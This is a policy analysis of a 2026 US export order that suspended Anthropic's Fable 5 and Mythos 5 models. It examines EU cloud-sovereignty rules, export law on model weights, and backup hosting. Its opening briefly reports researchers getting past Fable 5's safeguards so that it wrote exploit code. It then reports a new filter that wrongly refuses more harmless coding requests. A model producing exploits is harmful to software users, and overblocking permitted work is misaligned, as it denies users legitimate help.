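The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same. It objected that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users, but accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal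 process.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, but it reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

European customers lost both models whether they had bought access from Anthropic or from a cloud reseller. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so many customers could switch to an older one. The damage was probably modest, since the new models had been available for only three days and few customers could have built much on them. A similar order against a model that banks and hospitals had used for a year would do far more harm.

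On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. It restored access on its own platforms first and promised to do the same through the three cloud resellers as quickly as possible. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

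In the meantime, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. It had promised the US government expanded early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. European customers must accept the new filter, although Anthropic had worked out the response mainly with the US government.

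The European Commission said on 14 June that it was examining how the US export controls on Anthropic affected European users, and that such measures should not discriminate against partners. It called the order another example of why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026). Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) described it as an "Americans-only order". On 15 June, the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk, and called for cooperation (News.at, *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle*, 2026).

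The suspension came nine days after the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. The law firm William Fry argues on Mondaq that the suspension demonstrated the dependency European policymakers had been warning about. It did demonstrate dependence on American models, but it is much weaker evidence for the value of sovereign clouds.

### Why a sovereign host would not have helped

If Anthropic had licensed Fable 5 to S3NS, the French company that runs Google's technology, French staff would have operated the machines, and an American court would have found it hard to give S3NS orders. But the June order bound Anthropic, which would have had to tell S3NS to stop serving foreign users, who would have been nearly all of its users. S3NS could have complied or kept the model running in breach of its licence, without updates or support.

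Anthropic would probably have ensured in advance that S3NS could not refuse. A developer that has to obey such orders needs a way to cut off an uncooperative host, such as decryption keys that expire daily. Under the EU proposal, however, a provider at level 2 or above would have to block remote features that could disrupt its software. The host could therefore lose its sovereignty level because of a cutoff that the developer needs to comply with American law.

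A sovereign host would help against an order to the cloud provider. If the US government told Amazon to stop serving a European AI company, the company could continue on a French cloud, provided it had a copy of its weights and enough suitable chips there.

Other parts of the European Commission's proposal address dependence on American models more directly. Selected European frontier AI projects would get access to computing resources, and public buyers of innovative AI systems would have to give credit for a bidder's contribution to the European AI industry. The Commission suggests a maximum credit of 15 points out of 120, which might decide a close contest but would rarely outweigh a much better model.

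### US export rules on weights

Two features of American export law help explain the June order. Sending a controlled item abroad counts as an export, so copying controlled weights from Virginia to Frankfurt can require a licence even if the same company owns both data centres. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export", so an export order could cover Anthropic's foreign staff in San Francisco.

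The Commerce Department issued its first general rule on weights in January 2025. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, with exceptions for some allies. The rule did not cover weights that anyone could download. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

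It is unclear which general rule, if any, has replaced it. The June order was a letter to Anthropic alone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of AI users.

A published threshold would be easier for European customers to plan for, because they could at least see which models it covered. The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended on 30 June, but Anthropic did not suggest in its account of the settlement that the government had given up its power to impose new ones.

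### Are weights data or software under the EU proposal?

The sovereignty criteria in the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act contain no specific rule for model weights. The classification below is therefore an interpretation of the draft, which Parliament and the Council could still change.

If a ministry uploads model weights to a cloud it rents, they would naturally count as customer data. The European Commission's list of audit evidence counts anything the customer puts into the service or produces by using it as customer data. That would include a model the ministry has trained further on its own files. But the list defines a customer as a public body, so weights that a private developer uploads for its own business would not be customer data, even on a level 4 cloud.

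Model weights could count as **software** if the provider offers the model as part of its service. The proposal uses the definition of software in the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, and that definition refers to computer code. Weights are numbers that a program reads, so lawyers could argue either way.

The third possibility is that neither law governs the weights. In the preamble to its proposal (recital 10), the Commission counts remote access to an AI system as a cloud service but excludes the system itself and its underlying model. WSGR Data Advisor also reads the proposal as covering remotely hosted AI systems.

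| Level | Weights as customer data | Weights as the provider's software | Model outside the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Stay in the EU unless the public body decides otherwise; a foreign-controlled provider must prevent foreign access | Copy in the EU; for a foreign-owned model, no remote tampering and a plan for replacing it | No rule for the model, but the service that delivers it must meet level 2 |
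| 3 | As level 2, with EU citizens as staff and no foreign control of the provider, except from approved countries | As level 2, and no unjustified licence restrictions if a foreign company supplies the software | As above, for level 3 |
| 4 | Must stay in the EU if a risk assessment finds them sensitive; EU citizens as staff; no foreign control of the provider | No foreign control over how the model develops | As above, for level 4 |

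Whether a model counts as software matters most at level 4. Suppose a defence ministry wants to run a closed American model on a French level 4 cloud. If the model counts as software, the cloud cannot offer it at that level, because an American company controls its development. If it doesn't, the ministry could use it, even though an American order might later end the licence.

Recital 10 is probably the best guide for a model that the provider serves, because it deals with the question directly. But a recital cannot override the articles and annexes of a law. An auditor could also argue that a model outside the definition of the cloud service can still be part of its software supply chain.

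If weights are customer data, two rules may also conflict over whether they can leave the EU. At levels 2 and 3, a public body can let customer data leave, but data "generated by using the audited service" may not leave "in any case". Both rules might apply to a model that a foreign ministry trained on the service. A strict reading of the second rule would stop the ministry from sending its own model to its embassy in Tokyo.

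The criteria could also apply to an American developer that sold a ministry direct access to its model, because the developer would then be the cloud provider. At level 2, it would have to show that its American owners could not make it apply foreign sanctions or equivalent measures. Inside Global Tech interprets this requirement as covering trade controls, and the June order was one. According to Jones Day (2026), Virkkunen has said that the CLOUD Act already makes the stricter levels "difficult to reach" for American companies.

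Level 1 has no such criterion. A ministry could therefore use an American model for ordinary work at level 1 and lose access to it overnight, as European customers did in June.

An American developer that only licensed its weights to a European provider would be a software supplier. If it also helped to run the model, it would probably be a subcontractor. At levels 3 and 4, foreign control of that subcontractor would normally disqualify the service if the work might require access to sensitive or classified information.

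### EU citizens only, or Americans only?

The staffing rule at levels 3 and 4 conflicts with an order like the one of 12 June. The EU proposal would allow only EU citizens to work on the service, while the American order barred all foreign nationals from the models. If both applied to the same weights, only people with both EU and American citizenship could operate the machines without breaking either rule. If three of a Paris provider's forty administrators were also American, those three could hardly keep the service running day and night.

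Confidential computing might offer a partial solution. If the hardware kept administrators from reading the weights, the developer could argue that those administrators had no access to the model. But the protection on current accelerators has gaps. Officials at a French ministry are also foreign nationals under American law, so the order would still bar most of them from using the model, even if every administrator had dual citizenship.

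The US government could grant exceptions to trusted foreign organisations, but in June it approved American organisations first. On 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing access to Mythos 5 for other partners, including international ones.

### Should developers choose a host by its law?

Jurisdiction-aware hosting means choosing a cloud partly by which governments can give it orders. Its supporters can argue first that a European developer relying on an American-owned cloud could lose access to its machines because of a foreign policy dispute in which it has no part. If the developer kept a second copy of its model weights on a European cloud, it could resume work much sooner. Critics can reply that European clouds also rely on American chips and software. That reliance would be a serious problem in a cut-off lasting years, but a well-prepared European cloud could probably get through 19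 days without new deliveries.

The other benefit is protection from compelled copying. Published figures suggest that American criminal investigators rarely take European business customers' files from the large clouds, so this benefit may be small. But the weights of a frontier model may be a company's most valuable asset, and the developer cannot undo a disclosure. The argument is good for a European developer but weak for an American one, because the American government can demand the weights from the developer directly.

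The main objection is security, since a small provider may have fewer people than a hyperscaler to detect an intrusion. Supporters can answer that a SecNumCloud provider has passed a demanding evaluation and that the developer can add its own controls. But for the most capable closed models, theft by a hostile state is probably a greater danger than an American warrant, so a developer should reject a host that cannot protect the weights, whoever owns it.

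A backup host also means another copy to protect. In an invented example, a developer keeps its weights at four sites, each with a 1 per cent chance of theft in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 3.9 per cent. Adding a weaker fifth site, with a 3 per cent risk, raises it to about 6.8 per cent. The developer could limit the increase by moving a copy instead of adding one, or by encrypting the backup and keeping the key elsewhere until an emergency.

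The last objection is that the developer's home government might need to stop a model quickly if it turned out to be dangerous. The June order took both models offline worldwide soon after it arrived, which might not have happened if independent foreign hosts had held the weights and refused to cooperate.

European oversight could fill part of this gap. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and European governments have authority over hosts on their territory. But governments may disagree about the danger, as they did in June, when the US government saw a security risk while the EU warned against discrimination. Open weights offer continuity, with the drawback that neither government could recall every copy.

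An American developer therefore has little reason to use a qualified cloud to protect its weights, though its European customers may want one for their data. A European developer has more reason to use one, provided the host is secure enough. A public body that could not tolerate a sudden shutdown could use a closed American model for daily work and keep a tested open model on a European cloud as a backup, even if the backup is less capable.
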